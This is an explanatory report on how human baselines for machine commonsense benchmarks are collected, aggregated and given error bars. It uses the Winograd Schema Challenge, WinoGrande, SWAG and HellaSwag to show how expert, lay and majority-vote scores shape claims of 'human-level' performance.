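# Human baselines for machine commonsense benchmarks: expert and lay performance

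## What a human baseline is and how one is collected

A commonsense benchmark is a set of questions about everyday life that tests whether a computer program knows what most adults know without having studied it, for example that a dropped glass tends to break. Researchers usually publish it with a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same questions. If a model later matches or beats that score, people may call it "human-level" at common sense. How much that claim means depends heavily on how the researchers measured the baseline.

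Each question in a benchmark is an item. Here is an invented one:

> Dana left a tub of ice cream in her parked car all afternoon. What did she find when she came back? (a) a tub of liquid (b) a tub of hard ice cream (c) an empty tub

The writer of this item intends (a) as the answer. Before the item goes into the benchmark, three other people answer it. Two choose (a), and the third, who lives in Winnipeg and is thinking of January, chooses (b). The makers take a majority vote, so (a) becomes the gold label, the answer counted as correct. Later, a new group of people answers this and a few hundred other items. The percentage of their answers that match the gold labels is the human baseline.

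The Winnipeg answer is marked wrong, although nothing in the item rules it out. The makers could have offered an unknown-answer option, such as "not enough information", or removed the item through agreement filtering, which keeps only the items on which people agree with one another or with the gold label. Filtering gets rid of badly written items, but it also raises the human baseline by removing items that people would have "missed". In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) object to filtering for a different reason. They think the ambiguous items are the most useful ones for testing whether a model's judgments resemble people's.

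### Choosing the people

Researchers have to decide whose performance the baseline should represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Researchers more commonly recruit crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Most crowdworkers are laypeople, which here means that they have no specialist knowledge of the subject and had no part in making the test.

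Crowdworkers are not a cross-section of the public, and screening makes them less representative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people from a Prolific pool with experience of testing AI models, and required an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier work. This is a sensible way to get careful answers, but it means that the baseline describes careful, practised test-takers. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, required crowdworkers to be 23 or older with work experience, and none of them had helped to check the items beforehand. This separation matters because anyone who helped to set the gold labels would partly be marking their own answers.

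Many papers report an "expert" baseline, and they use the word for quite different people. Some mean a subject specialist, such as a chemist who answers chemistry questions. For *SciPredict* (2026), where the task is to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, researchers recruited a group in which 74.4% held doctorates and matched each person's field to the questions. Others mean a maker of the test, often one of the paper's own authors. And sometimes the expert is a trained annotator, a person who has learned the labelling rules from written guidelines and practice items. (An annotator is anyone who labels items or answers them for a baseline, trained or not.)

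Specialists are a sensible reference for subjects that have them, but common sense is, more or less by definition, knowledge that most adults share, so it is hard to say who would have more of it. A food scientist knows more than Dana about the melting point of ice cream, but the item does not require that knowledge. A psychologist may have studied everyday reasoning for decades without being better at it. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts even treat common sense as a property of a population, which makes it hard to call any individual an expert in it.

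An "expert" on a commonsense benchmark is nearly always a test maker or a trained annotator, and a high score means something different in each case. Test makers know what the item writer intended because they wrote or discussed the items. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises against using any members of the research team, since they bring systematic biases about how to do the task. A trained annotator's score mostly shows how well a person can learn the benchmark's conventions, rather than what an ordinary adult would answer unprompted.

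### Setting the conditions

After recruiting participants, researchers decide how much to prepare them. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions as the model, with the same worked examples if there are any. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, recommend solid training and better pay, to mimic the effort that developers put into improving their systems. These recommendations conflict somewhat. A model may have seen thousands of similar items before the test, so giving people only the model's prompt is equal treatment in a fairly narrow sense. But a long training course turns laypeople into trained annotators, and the baseline no longer describes laypeople.

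Few people will answer several thousand items, so researchers usually use a random sample of the items. Cowley and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to check that people understand the task and that the pay is fair, and randomizing the order of items for each person. They also recommend including attention checks, which are items with an obvious answer that catch people who click without reading. In their demonstration, 10% of the trials were attention checks or very easy items, and participants earned roughly $15 an hour. Declerck and colleagues add that people and models should answer the same items, because a different sample may be easier.

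Human accuracy also depends on how much time people get. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about images under four conditions. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the image or also before it. Accuracy on the same items ranged from 66.9% in the hardest condition to 81.0% in the easiest. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people who saw the image for only 80 milliseconds, and 6 beat the people who knew the question beforehand and had unlimited time. Written tests don't limit viewing time to 80 milliseconds, so the size of this effect will not carry over to commonsense tests in text. The direction plausibly does, since crowdworkers who earn a fixed fee per item have a reason to hurry. The number of answer options also affected accuracy. On a subset of items, people scored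 16 to 21 points lower with the original two to five options than with only two.

The last condition is which tools participants may use. The 424 Prolific participants could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting. Rules about tools matter more for a commonsense test in 2026 than they used to, because if a worker asks a chatbot about Dana's ice cream, the human baseline partly measures the chatbot.

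### Turning many answers into one score

If five laypeople each answer the same 100 two-option items and each gets 80 right, researchers can report at least four different human baselines from those answers.

The plainest is the average individual, which here is 80%. It estimates how a typical person from this group would do, and it is the natural thing to set beside one model that answers once. It does assume that the gold labels are right. Where that is in doubt, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) has a way to put a ceiling on the average person's true accuracy using only how often people agree. If two people are both right, they agree, so the chance that both are right cannot exceed the chance that they agree. If, in addition, one person's being right never makes another less likely to be right, the product of their two accuracies cannot exceed it either. Averaging over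 all pairs of $K$ annotators (and counting each annotator as agreeing perfectly with themselves) gives

$$\text{average accuracy} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\text{annotators } i \text{ and } j \text{ agree})}$$

With five annotators who agree pairwise 80% of the time, the average under the root is 0.84 and the ceiling is about 92%.

The majority vote gives a higher number. If five people each answer 80% of the items correctly and make their mistakes independently, the vote is right on about 94%. This is a fair reference for how well people do when they pool their answers. Real mistakes are rarely independent, so the gain is usually smaller, and on some items the vote lowers the score. If three of the five annotators live in Winnipeg and miss the ice cream item, the average individual score on that item is 0.4, but the majority vote scores 0. Ying and colleagues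 make the related objection that a majority vote discards the spread of people's judgments.

Using a majority vote as the answer key also changes how good a model looks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three human coders individually, then with the coders' majority vote. The models agreed more with the vote, by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The gain was nearly the same (0.07) when a vote across several models was compared with individual coders, so most of it seems to come from voting itself.

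Some researchers use the best individual performance as the human baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, had at least two specialists attempt each task and used the best attempt as the baseline for that task. This method suits the question of whether a model has passed the strongest person available. But the best score tends to rise with the number of people tested. If everyone has a true ability of 80%, luck alone will raise the best score on a 100-item test to about 85 among five people and about 87 among twenty. Burnell and colleagues avoid the maximum partly because its uncertainty is hard to quantify. They would instead report the percentage of people the model outperforms.

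Finally, researchers can hold out one annotator and treat the majority answer of the others as correct, then repeat this for each annotator in turn. Kang and colleagues use this method to measure how consistent their participants are. It needs no gold label from the test makers, and it shows how well one person's answers predict everyone else's, which is close to what many people mean by common sense. But if each person is scored against the vote of four others and a model is scored against the vote of all five, the comparison is uneven because the model has a slightly more reliable answer key.

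It is easy to mix these methods by accident. The SWAG paper, which introduces a benchmark about how everyday scenes continue, compares one expert with a vote of crowdworkers, so the comparison changes both who answers and how their answers are combined.

### How far off the score could be

A baseline from 100 items would have come out differently with another 100. The usual measure of this wobble is the standard error. For a score $p$ (written as a fraction) on $n$ items it is

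$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. With 90 right out of 100 it is 3 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the familiar 95% interval, about 84 to 96.

This standard error formula works badly on short tests and for scores close to 100%, and human scores on easy commonsense items tend to be that high. If someone gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of various lengths and found that, with 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval (or a Bayesian equivalent).

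The trouble with the simple interval is that it computes the standard error from the observed score $\hat{p}$. Wilson's method goes through every possible true score $p$, computes the standard error that $p$ would imply, and keeps $p$ if the observed score lies within $z$ of those standard errors:

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, and its two roots are the ends of the interval. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) has the full derivation. The result is

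$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. Some worked values:

| Right answers | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4 to 104.6 | 76.4 to 99.1 |
| 20 of 20 | 100 to 100 | 83.9 to 100 |
| 90 of 100 | 84.1 to 95.9 | 82.6 to 94.5 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88.1 to 91.9 | 88.0 to 91.7 |

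The choice of items matters most when a claim extends beyond the benchmark to questions of the same kind. If people have answered every item and the claim is only about those items, the choice adds no uncertainty. *New Report*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, centres on this distinction.

The formulas above do not account for the sample of people. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces this point to the psychologist Herbert Clark, who argued that an experiment on language samples from both a population of words and a population of participants, and that a result can fail to generalize over either one. Five people's answers to 100 items are therefore not 500 independent data points. Miller warns that repeated answers to one item are not independent draws. One person's answers to 100 items are not independent either, because that person may be unusually careful or tired.

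If $m$ people all answer the same $n$ items, the variance of their average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{mn}$$

where $\sigma_P$ is how much people differ in ability, $\sigma_I$ is how much items differ in difficulty, and $\sigma_R$ covers everything else. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) has separate terms for workers and items in the same spirit. To see what this does, take an average score of 90% and suppose that $\sigma_P$ is 6 points, $\sigma_I$ is 20 and $\sigma_R$ is about 21.5 (invented but not outlandish values). Five people on 100 items then give a standard error of 3.5 points. Ten times as many items bring it down to 2.8, while ten times as many people bring it down to 2.2. For a single expert who answers 1,000 items, the simple formula gives 0.9 points. The fuller one gives 6.1, if the score is supposed to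 stand for people like that expert.

Nobody can do this calculation from a percentage alone. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced image-question benchmarks. About half reported no human baseline, and another 27.7% gave a human score without the number of participants. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Declerck and colleagues also recommend that benchmark makers publish every individual answer, so that anyone can recompute the baseline by combining the answers differently.

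## The Winograd Schema Challenge: laypeople scored against the designers' answers

The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense with pronouns. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Its best-known sentence is:

> The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.

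In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who published a similar pair in 1972. The contestant sees only one sentence of each pair, chosen at random, so a method that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the noun closest to the pronoun, does no better than guessing.

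In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wanted laypeople as the human reference for their benchmark. The answers were to be "obvious to the human reader", by which they meant "your Aunt Edna", an untrained person who can answer immediately and ideally never notices that the pronoun is ambiguous. A program would pass if it came near to human success, which they presumed would be close to 100%. They expected experts to be a problem, since a linguist who studies a sentence professionally might take far-fetched readings seriously.

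The gold labels, though, came from the designers. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. The designers threw out candidates they found ambiguous, such as "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner", where either man could have won. The human baseline is the share of answers on the remaining schemas that match the designers' intended answers.

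### Bender's crowdworkers

David Bender measured this baseline in 2015 with 403 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each answered 40 questions, taking about 15 seconds per question, and together they gave the intended answer 92.1% of the time. They gave about 16,000 answers to 143 schemas, or more than 50 per sentence if spread evenly, so a small sample can't explain much of the 8-point gap from full agreement with the designers.

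His participants were US residents who spoke English fluently. Isaak and Michael (2018), in *A Data-Driven Metric of Hardness for WSC Sentences*, report that he examined the errors and found that some people did not know some of the concepts in the sentences, and that their accuracy varied with how familiar the concepts were. Levesque and colleagues had anticipated this. In one of their schemas, a ball crashes through a table because "it" is made of styrofoam, and they noted that the answer is obvious only to someone who knows what styrofoam is.

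Isaak and Michael gave the first 100 sentences to 126 students in Cyprus, aged 11 to 15. The students averaged 60.8%, compared with 91% for Bender's adults on the same sentences. Most were not native speakers, but the nine native speakers scored even lower (54.8%), which Isaak and Michael take as a hint that age mattered more than language. I would not rely on this comparison, because the students took the test during a school break for a chocolate bar, and the native speakers' score comes from nine students answering 25 questions each.

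### The 2016 tests

The organisers tested their material on people before the only Winograd Schema Challenge contest, held at an AI conference in July 2016. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) covers 89 new schemas and 108 "pronoun disambiguation problems", which are lightly edited passages from literature in which a pronoun has two to five possible referents and there is no twin sentence. Guessing would score about 44% on the pronoun problems.

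The 21 participants were recruited through email lists of New York University's computer science department, where Davis worked. They had to speak English fluently and could not be experts in linguistics. Seven were native speakers, and 17 were current students in the department. They worked on paper, and nobody saw both halves of the same schema. Nineteen people answered the pronoun problems, and nine answered each half of the schemas.

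Overall, 91% of the laypeople's answers matched the designers'. The average was 90.9% on the pronoun problems and 92% and 93% on the two sets of schema halves. Individual scores on the pronoun problems ranged from 76% to 100%. Native speakers averaged 95% and non-native speakers 88%. Davis and colleagues called this gap suggestive but probably not statistically significant with so few people, and noted that three low scorers accounted for most of it.

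The study reports every participant's score, so anyone can test the gap between native and non-native speakers. A Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally, gives a p-value of about 0.01. The gap is therefore probably real, at least for these problems, although the only perfect score came from a non-native speaker. This matters for the baseline because two-thirds of the participants were not native speakers, whereas Levesque and colleagues wrote the test for adults whose first language is English.

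Davis and colleagues wrote that the data "cannot support any general conclusions about human abilities" to work out pronouns. The 19 participants did not represent any particular population, and they were presumably well educated and good at tests. The problems were also not typical of pronouns in general, and ordinary reading offers more context. With so few people and a standard deviation of 7.6 points, the 95% interval for the average on the pronoun problems is roughly 87 to 94, and it applies only to people like the participants.

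### An "X" for people but not for machines

Participants could write "X" if they thought an item was ambiguous. The designers offered them this option to find badly built items, since they had not intended any item to be ambiguous. The competing programs would gain nothing by choosing it. Without the option, people faced with an ambiguous item would have to guess between two nouns and would pick the intended one half the time by chance, which would hide the flaw.

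This scores people slightly more harshly than machines. An X could never match the designers' answer, so a careful reader who marked X after thinking of an unusual exception lost the point, while a program that guessed had an even chance of getting it. Davis and colleagues raise a possible bias in the other direction. Participants may have sensed that the designers did not want an X and, consciously or not, avoided writing one, which would make the items look more obvious than they were. The paper does not report the number of X answers, so it is hard to say how much either effect mattered. *WSC+* (2024), a later variant of the challenge, includes deliberately ambiguous items on which "neither" earns credit. Most of the errors GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 made on these items came from picking one of the nouns.

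### Keeping the items people agreed on

The organisers then picked 60 of the 108 pronoun problems for the first round of the contest. All 19 participants had given the intended answer on 33 of these, 18 participants on another 19 problems, and 16 or 17 participants on the other eight. The participants' answers matched the designers' 96.75% of the time on these 60 problems, compared with 90.89% on the full set. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a statistically sound measure.

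Part of the rise is luck. Suppose all 108 problems had been equally clear, and each participant had a 90.9% chance of giving the intended answer on each. By chance, all 19 participants would still have given the intended answer on some problems, and only 15 on others. Picking the best 60 would then have shown agreement of about 95.5%, though a new group would have scored 90.9% on the same 60. The real problems differed in clarity, since 42 of them got a perfect score and luck alone would have produced about 18. The selection therefore removed bad items, but 96.75% is probably higher than new participants would have scored. Using one group to choose the items and another to set the baseline would avoid this problem.

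Even with a new group, filtering problems by agreement would partly determine the human baseline. If the organisers had kept only the 42 unanimous problems, the baseline would have been 100%, and if they had kept every problem, it would have been 91%. They could have got almost any figure in between from the same answers by moving the cutoff.

I think the filtering was still reasonable for what the organisers wanted. A Winograd schema is supposed to be easy for people, so a sentence that half the participants misread is a failed schema. Fewer than half of the participants gave the intended answer on three of the 178 schema halves, and nobody should mark a program down for missing those. But the filtered score doesn't show how well people understand pronouns, and matching it doesn't show that a program can handle the sentences people disagree about, because the organisers had removed them.

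A filter that requires every annotator to be right also gets stricter as annotators are added. *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz) required at least three annotators and unanimous correct answers on at least 90% of the items. If each annotator is independently right 97% of the time, three will all be right on 91% of the items, but 19 will all be right on only 56%. In 2016, all 19 annotators were right on 55% of the contest problems, so the set failed the 90% rule, though it would probably have passed with three annotators.

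Those rules set the bar for a prize at 90% or three points below the agreement among people, whichever was higher. Applied to 96.75%, this would give 93.75%. Davis and colleagues instead concluded that 90% was a conservative bar for "near human" ability, and noted that it fitted Bender's 92%. That bar was lenient, since a program could miss 6 of the 60 problems and still reach it, while the average participant had missed about 2.

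### WinoGrande: a vote on filtered items

The original collection has fewer than 300 sentences. For *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write roughly 77,000 more. Three other crowdworkers checked each one. An item passed if most of the checkers chose the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words right around the pronoun did not give the answer away. About 68% passed. An algorithm then removed items that simple classifiers could answer from statistical patterns, which left 12,282, including a test set of 1,767.

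The human baseline on that test set is 94.0%, scored by the majority vote of three crowdworkers. Items stayed in the set only if the checkers' vote matched the gold label, so the 94% must come from new answers. It is below 100% partly because some items passed the check by luck. Some were also flawed, such as one that Kocijan and colleagues found in the final set about a waiter who can't cover round tables with square tablecloths "because the tables were square".

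If the three voters made their mistakes independently, a vote that is right 94% of the time implies that each of them was right about 85% of the time. Real mistakes overlap, so the typical crowdworker was probably right between 85% and 94% of the time. Sakaguchi and colleagues also had their workers answer the original Winograd sentences and got 96.5%, over 4 points above Bender's result. If that score also came from a vote, the voting could explain the whole difference, since a vote among three of Bender's workers would have been right up to 98% of the time. Later papers that cite the 94% figure leave this out. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), for instance, gives it simply as human performance on the test set.

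### The German study

In *A German WSC dataset comparing coreference resolution by humans and machines*, Petersen and Spalek (2025) collected ten answers per item and reported them both ways. They took 25 pairs from the original challenge, translated them by machine and corrected them by hand. Another 25 came from a machine-translated version of WinoGrande, which they left uncorrected. They replaced the pronoun with a gap, and 100 native speakers of German filled it with *er*, *sie* or *es* (he, she or it). German nouns have grammatical gender, so the choice of pronoun usually shows which noun the person meant.

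| Items | Average individual | Majority vote of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | 72.9% | 87% |
| 50 from the original challenge | 85% | 100% |
| 50 from WinoGrande | 61% | 74% |

All ten people agreed on only 28 of the 100 items. On 21 items, each of the three pronouns got at least one vote. These individual scores are not comparable with the English ones, because people had three options instead of two. The gap between the two halves of the table is also hard to interpret, because researchers wrote one half and crowdworkers the other, and a human corrected the translation of only the researchers' half.

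The 13 items on which the majority disagreed with the gold label all came from WinoGrande. In one, Clara cooks vegetables in the oven instead of the microwave because ___ makes them taste crispier. The gold label is *er*, the oven. Most people wrote *es*, meaning that cooking them this way makes them crispier, which is also correct German. Petersen and Spalek found that this kind of reading explained 8 of the 13. When they excluded the items on which the majority had chosen *es* against the gold label, accuracy rose to 97% for the majority vote and 80% for the average individual. The English version offers only the two nouns, so a reader with this interpretation has to pick the oven and is marked correct. The two-option format presumably accounts for some of the high agreement on such items.

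### How models beat the challenge

In the 2016 contest the best program scored 58%, and the organisers never held the second round. Kocijan and colleagues date the first big jump in scores to May 2019, when a language model with extra training on pronoun problems reached 72.5% on 273 of the original sentences. In November 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further on WinoGrande.

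That put a model just over the 90% threshold, although on different sentences from the contest's. The model was still 2 points behind Bender's crowdworkers and more than 6 behind those of Sakaguchi and colleagues, but it beat a third human score for the same 273 sentences, 86.5%, which another group had reported in a footnote without describing its method. Whether a model was "human-level" on the challenge in 2019 therefore depended on the human baseline used. On WinoGrande itself, the best model's score rose from 79% to about 91% by 2021, compared with 94% for the human vote.

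Levesque and colleagues had claimed that a program that passed would very probably be showing behaviour that we would call thinking in people. By 2022, researchers including Davis and Morgenstern had declared the challenge defeated and withdrawn that claim. Kocijan and colleagues judge that the test was easy for people and easy to grade, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They point out that about 14% of the 273 sentences can be solved by plain word association (one "repairs" a roof, not a fallen tree), and that models had trained on enormous amounts of text and often on thousands of similar practice items. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow task.

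Studies that changed the sentences also give good reason not to treat equal scores as equal ability, since people and models can lose the same 8 points on quite different sentences. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) made small changes, such as switching the number or gender of the nouns, which hardly affected people but disrupted the models' performance. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased WinoGrande sentences and found that models' scores fell, and memorised test items did not seem to explain the whole drop. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, likewise finds that models can score well on benchmarks yet fail after slight changes that a person would be expected to handle. These results are about the models of their time, and stronger models may well do better.

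The gold labels have held up well. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took a sample of 200 Winograd questions and inspected every one that at least one leading model got wrong. They removed 5 as badly written and found no wrong labels, though this method misses any bad question on which all the models happened to agree with the label. They kept a question about someone who can't find a spoon and stirs their coffee with a pen, until "it" gets full of ink. Most of the leading models of January 2025 wrongly took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee.

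## SWAG and HellaSwag: one expert against a vote of crowdworkers

SWAG is a 2018 benchmark in which each item describes a moment in a video and offers four endings, and the person or model chooses the one most likely to happen next. In one item, a woman takes a seat at a piano on a stage. The ending labeled correct is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong endings has her sitting on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

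*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) reported that an "expert" chose the gold label 85% of the time, while a majority vote of five crowdworkers chose it 88% of the time. Within months a language model scored 86%, and other researchers wrote that it did better than individual human experts. Both human scores come from just 100 items.

### Real endings and generated ones

Zellers and colleagues made the items from pairs of consecutive captions in two collections, one about YouTube clips and one about films. The first caption and the subject of the second form the question. The rest of the second caption is the gold label, whether or not most people would have guessed it.

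A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each question. Zellers and colleagues then picked the most deceptive ones using a method they call adversarial filtering, which was meant to stop a program from choosing the right ending just by noticing that machine-written ones sound odd. They split the items at random into two parts and trained a classifier on one part to tell real endings from generated ones by style, such as length and word choice. They then ran it on the other part and replaced the generated endings it easily spotted with others that fooled it. They repeated this with new random splits until the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

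Finally, a crowdworker read each question with six endings (the real one and five generated ones) and picked the best and second best. The researchers kept the item if the real ending was one of those two, which happened 73.7% of the time. That figure includes the 20.2% of cases in which the real ending came second and the researchers deleted the ending the worker had preferred. After the first 1,000 items, only one worker checked each.

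This is agreement filtering with only one worker per item. At about 20 cents per item, it was a cheap way to remove the worst items, but a wrong ending that one worker disliked may appeal to most other people. In another SWAG item, a girl is going across a set of monkey bars. The gold label is that she reaches the end and stands on a wooden plank. Choosing the ending in which she "jumps up and does a back flip" hardly shows a lack of common sense, since the question mentions no plank.

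### The first author and five crowdworkers

The "expert" was the paper's first author. He was a test maker, in this report's terms, and presumably had a good idea of what the generated endings tended to look like.

The crowdworkers were also a selected group. Workers had to pass a screening task before they could check items, and only the best scorers could continue. Anyone who then put the real ending in the top two less than 55% of the time lost access to the work (chance is 33%). The five people who set the human baseline presumably came from the same pool. If so, the screening had removed some of the people most likely to disagree with the gold labels, which would raise the baseline by an unknown amount.

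The table gives the scores on the 100 items, with the two calculations that follow.

| Who answered | Score | Wilson 95% interval | Expected score if workers' errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average crowdworker | 82.8% | | |
| Majority vote of three | 85% | 77 to 91 | 92% |
| Majority vote of five | 88% | 80 to 93 | 96% |
| First author | 85% | 77 to 91 | |

The 82.8% score appears to be an average over all five workers. One person answering 100 items can score only a whole-number percentage, but 414 correct answers out of 500 give 82.8%.

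The intervals for the first author and for the vote of five overlap almost completely. The two sides probably answered the same 100 items, so an item-by-item comparison is more sensitive, but it doesn't show a clear difference either. The vote was right on three more items than the first author. This gap would be the strongest evidence of a real difference if those were the only items on which one side was right and the other wrong. Even then, if the two sides were equally good, all three items would favour the same side a quarter of the time.

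The second calculation concerns the voting. If each worker is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, at least two of three are right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

and at least three of five with probability

$$p^5+5p^4(1-p)+10p^3(1-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.828$, these come to about 92% and 96%. (With four options, a vote can also succeed when two people are right and the other three each pick a different wrong answer, so the independent figures should be slightly higher.) The observed scores were 85% and 88%, and both expected values lie outside the intervals. Chance in the choice of items is therefore not a good explanation for the gap, and the workers must have been missing many of the same items.

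Nearly the same numbers would result if everyone missed the same 12 of every 100 items and got each of the other 88 right about 94% of the time. The average worker would then score 82.8%, and the vote of five would score 87.8%. Real items surely don't divide this neatly, but the example shows how small the gain from voting becomes when everyone misses the same items.

These shared errors could arise because the items depend on something most workers don't know, or because two endings are equally sensible and the video happened to continue with the less popular one. The monkey bars example suggests the second explanation, as does a small follow-up. For 100 items that their best model had missed, Zellers and colleagues showed five workers the gold label next to the wrong ending the model chose. The workers preferred the gold label 94% of the time, but in explaining their choices they gave "both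 endings seem equally likely" as a reason 12% of the time.

### What a three-point gap can mean

The 88% is a vote of crowdworkers, while the 85% is the first author's score alone. The average individual crowdworker scored 82.8%, slightly below the first author, but this gap is also too small to interpret. The data are no evidence that laypeople have more common sense than the person who built the test, and little evidence that they have less.

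The expert, a motivated test maker, missed 15 items, while the average worker missed about 17. If the workers' misses had come mainly from carelessness or thin knowledge of everyday life, he should have done much better than they did. The most likely explanation is that a fair share of the gold labels are hard for anyone to guess. Checking this would require knowing whether he and the workers missed the same items, and the paper has no such breakdown.

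Zellers and colleagues instead argued that the effective upper bound for the dataset was probably higher than 88%, since five workers had outperformed the expert. That may be true, but a larger panel would not easily reach that bound. As a panel grows, its score approaches the proportion of items on which the gold label is the most popular answer, and this proportion is well below 100% because workers make some of the same errors.

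Measuring an advantage for experts would take a larger study. Suppose an expert and a layperson answer the same items, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the items, which is a plausible assumption. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points then requires about 1,300 items. That study would still compare only two people. A claim about experts in general would need several experts, and either individual scores on both sides or votes of equal size.

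### How BERT came to "outperform" an expert

In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia. After further training on SWAG's 73,000 training items, it got 86.3% of the 20,000 test items right. The best model in the SWAG paper two months earlier had scored 59.2%.

Writers differed on how BERT's SWAG score compared with human performance. Cade Metz wrote in the New York Times that BERT had answered the questions "just as well as humans did" (reprinted in Picciano, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence and a Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence!*). The human score he gave was for the vote of five crowdworkers, and it was slightly higher than BERT's. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, went further and wrote that BERT "outperforms individual expert human annotators" on SWAG.

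The word "individual" is accurate, and it shows that the claim was not about beating the vote. The plural "annotators" is harder to defend, because the only expert was the first author, who got 85 of 100 items right. Two more right answers would have put him ahead of BERT. BERT's score of 86.3 comes from 20,000 items and is precise to within about half a point, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the expert's score, whose interval of 77 to 91 easily includes BERT's. The expert and BERT also answered different sets of items.

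The average crowdworker's score would have been a better basis for a claim about individuals. It rests on 500 answers from five people, and BERT scored 3.5 points higher. With so few items and people, this doesn't settle the matter, but it makes it fairly plausible that BERT matched the gold labels at least as often as a typical screened worker did. Later models also scored higher than the vote of five. *BERT-LARGE*, a page in an archive of results from the site Papers with Code, lists 90.8% as the best SWAG score, from a model named DeBERTa. That score is still within the interval for the vote.

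BERT may not have been solving SWAG the way people did. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, and it picked the gold label 74.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% with the question. When they kept the question but scrambled the words within each ending, accuracy fell by less than 10 points. When they removed the question and scrambled the endings, it was 60.4%. BERT had evidently found traces of machine writing that the older classifiers used in the filtering had missed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where some of SWAG's makers worked, told the Times that BERT had passed the test but that machines were still a long way from human common sense.

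### HellaSwag: from 60% to 94% by filtering

HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, has 70,000 items of the same form. It dropped the film captions, kept YouTube captions and added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. Its wrong endings came from a stronger language model, OpenAI's first GPT, and BERT was the classifier in the adversarial filtering. The best model in the 2019 paper scored 47.3%, and the human baseline was 95.6%. HellaSwag has no expert score, and from this benchmark on, "human performance" in this family of benchmarks means a vote of five crowdworkers.

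People did worse on the raw items, before any human checking. The vote of five crowdworkers matched the gold label on 93.5% of the WikiHow items but only 60% of the video-caption items. Zellers and colleagues put the difference down to length, since the WikiHow endings were about three times as long and gave the generator more chances to write something absurd.

The researchers then filtered in several rounds. Each worker rated the real ending and five generated ones. The researchers kept the three generated endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two before the next worker saw the item. They weighted each worker's ratings by how well that worker had done so far, and they barred people who tended to prefer generated endings to real ones. In some items the workers didn't like the real ending, and no change to the wrong endings could fix that. So the researchers ranked the items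 by the estimated probability that workers would choose the gold label, and kept the best 25,000 video items and the best 45,000 WikiHow items. On the video items, the human baseline rose to 94%.

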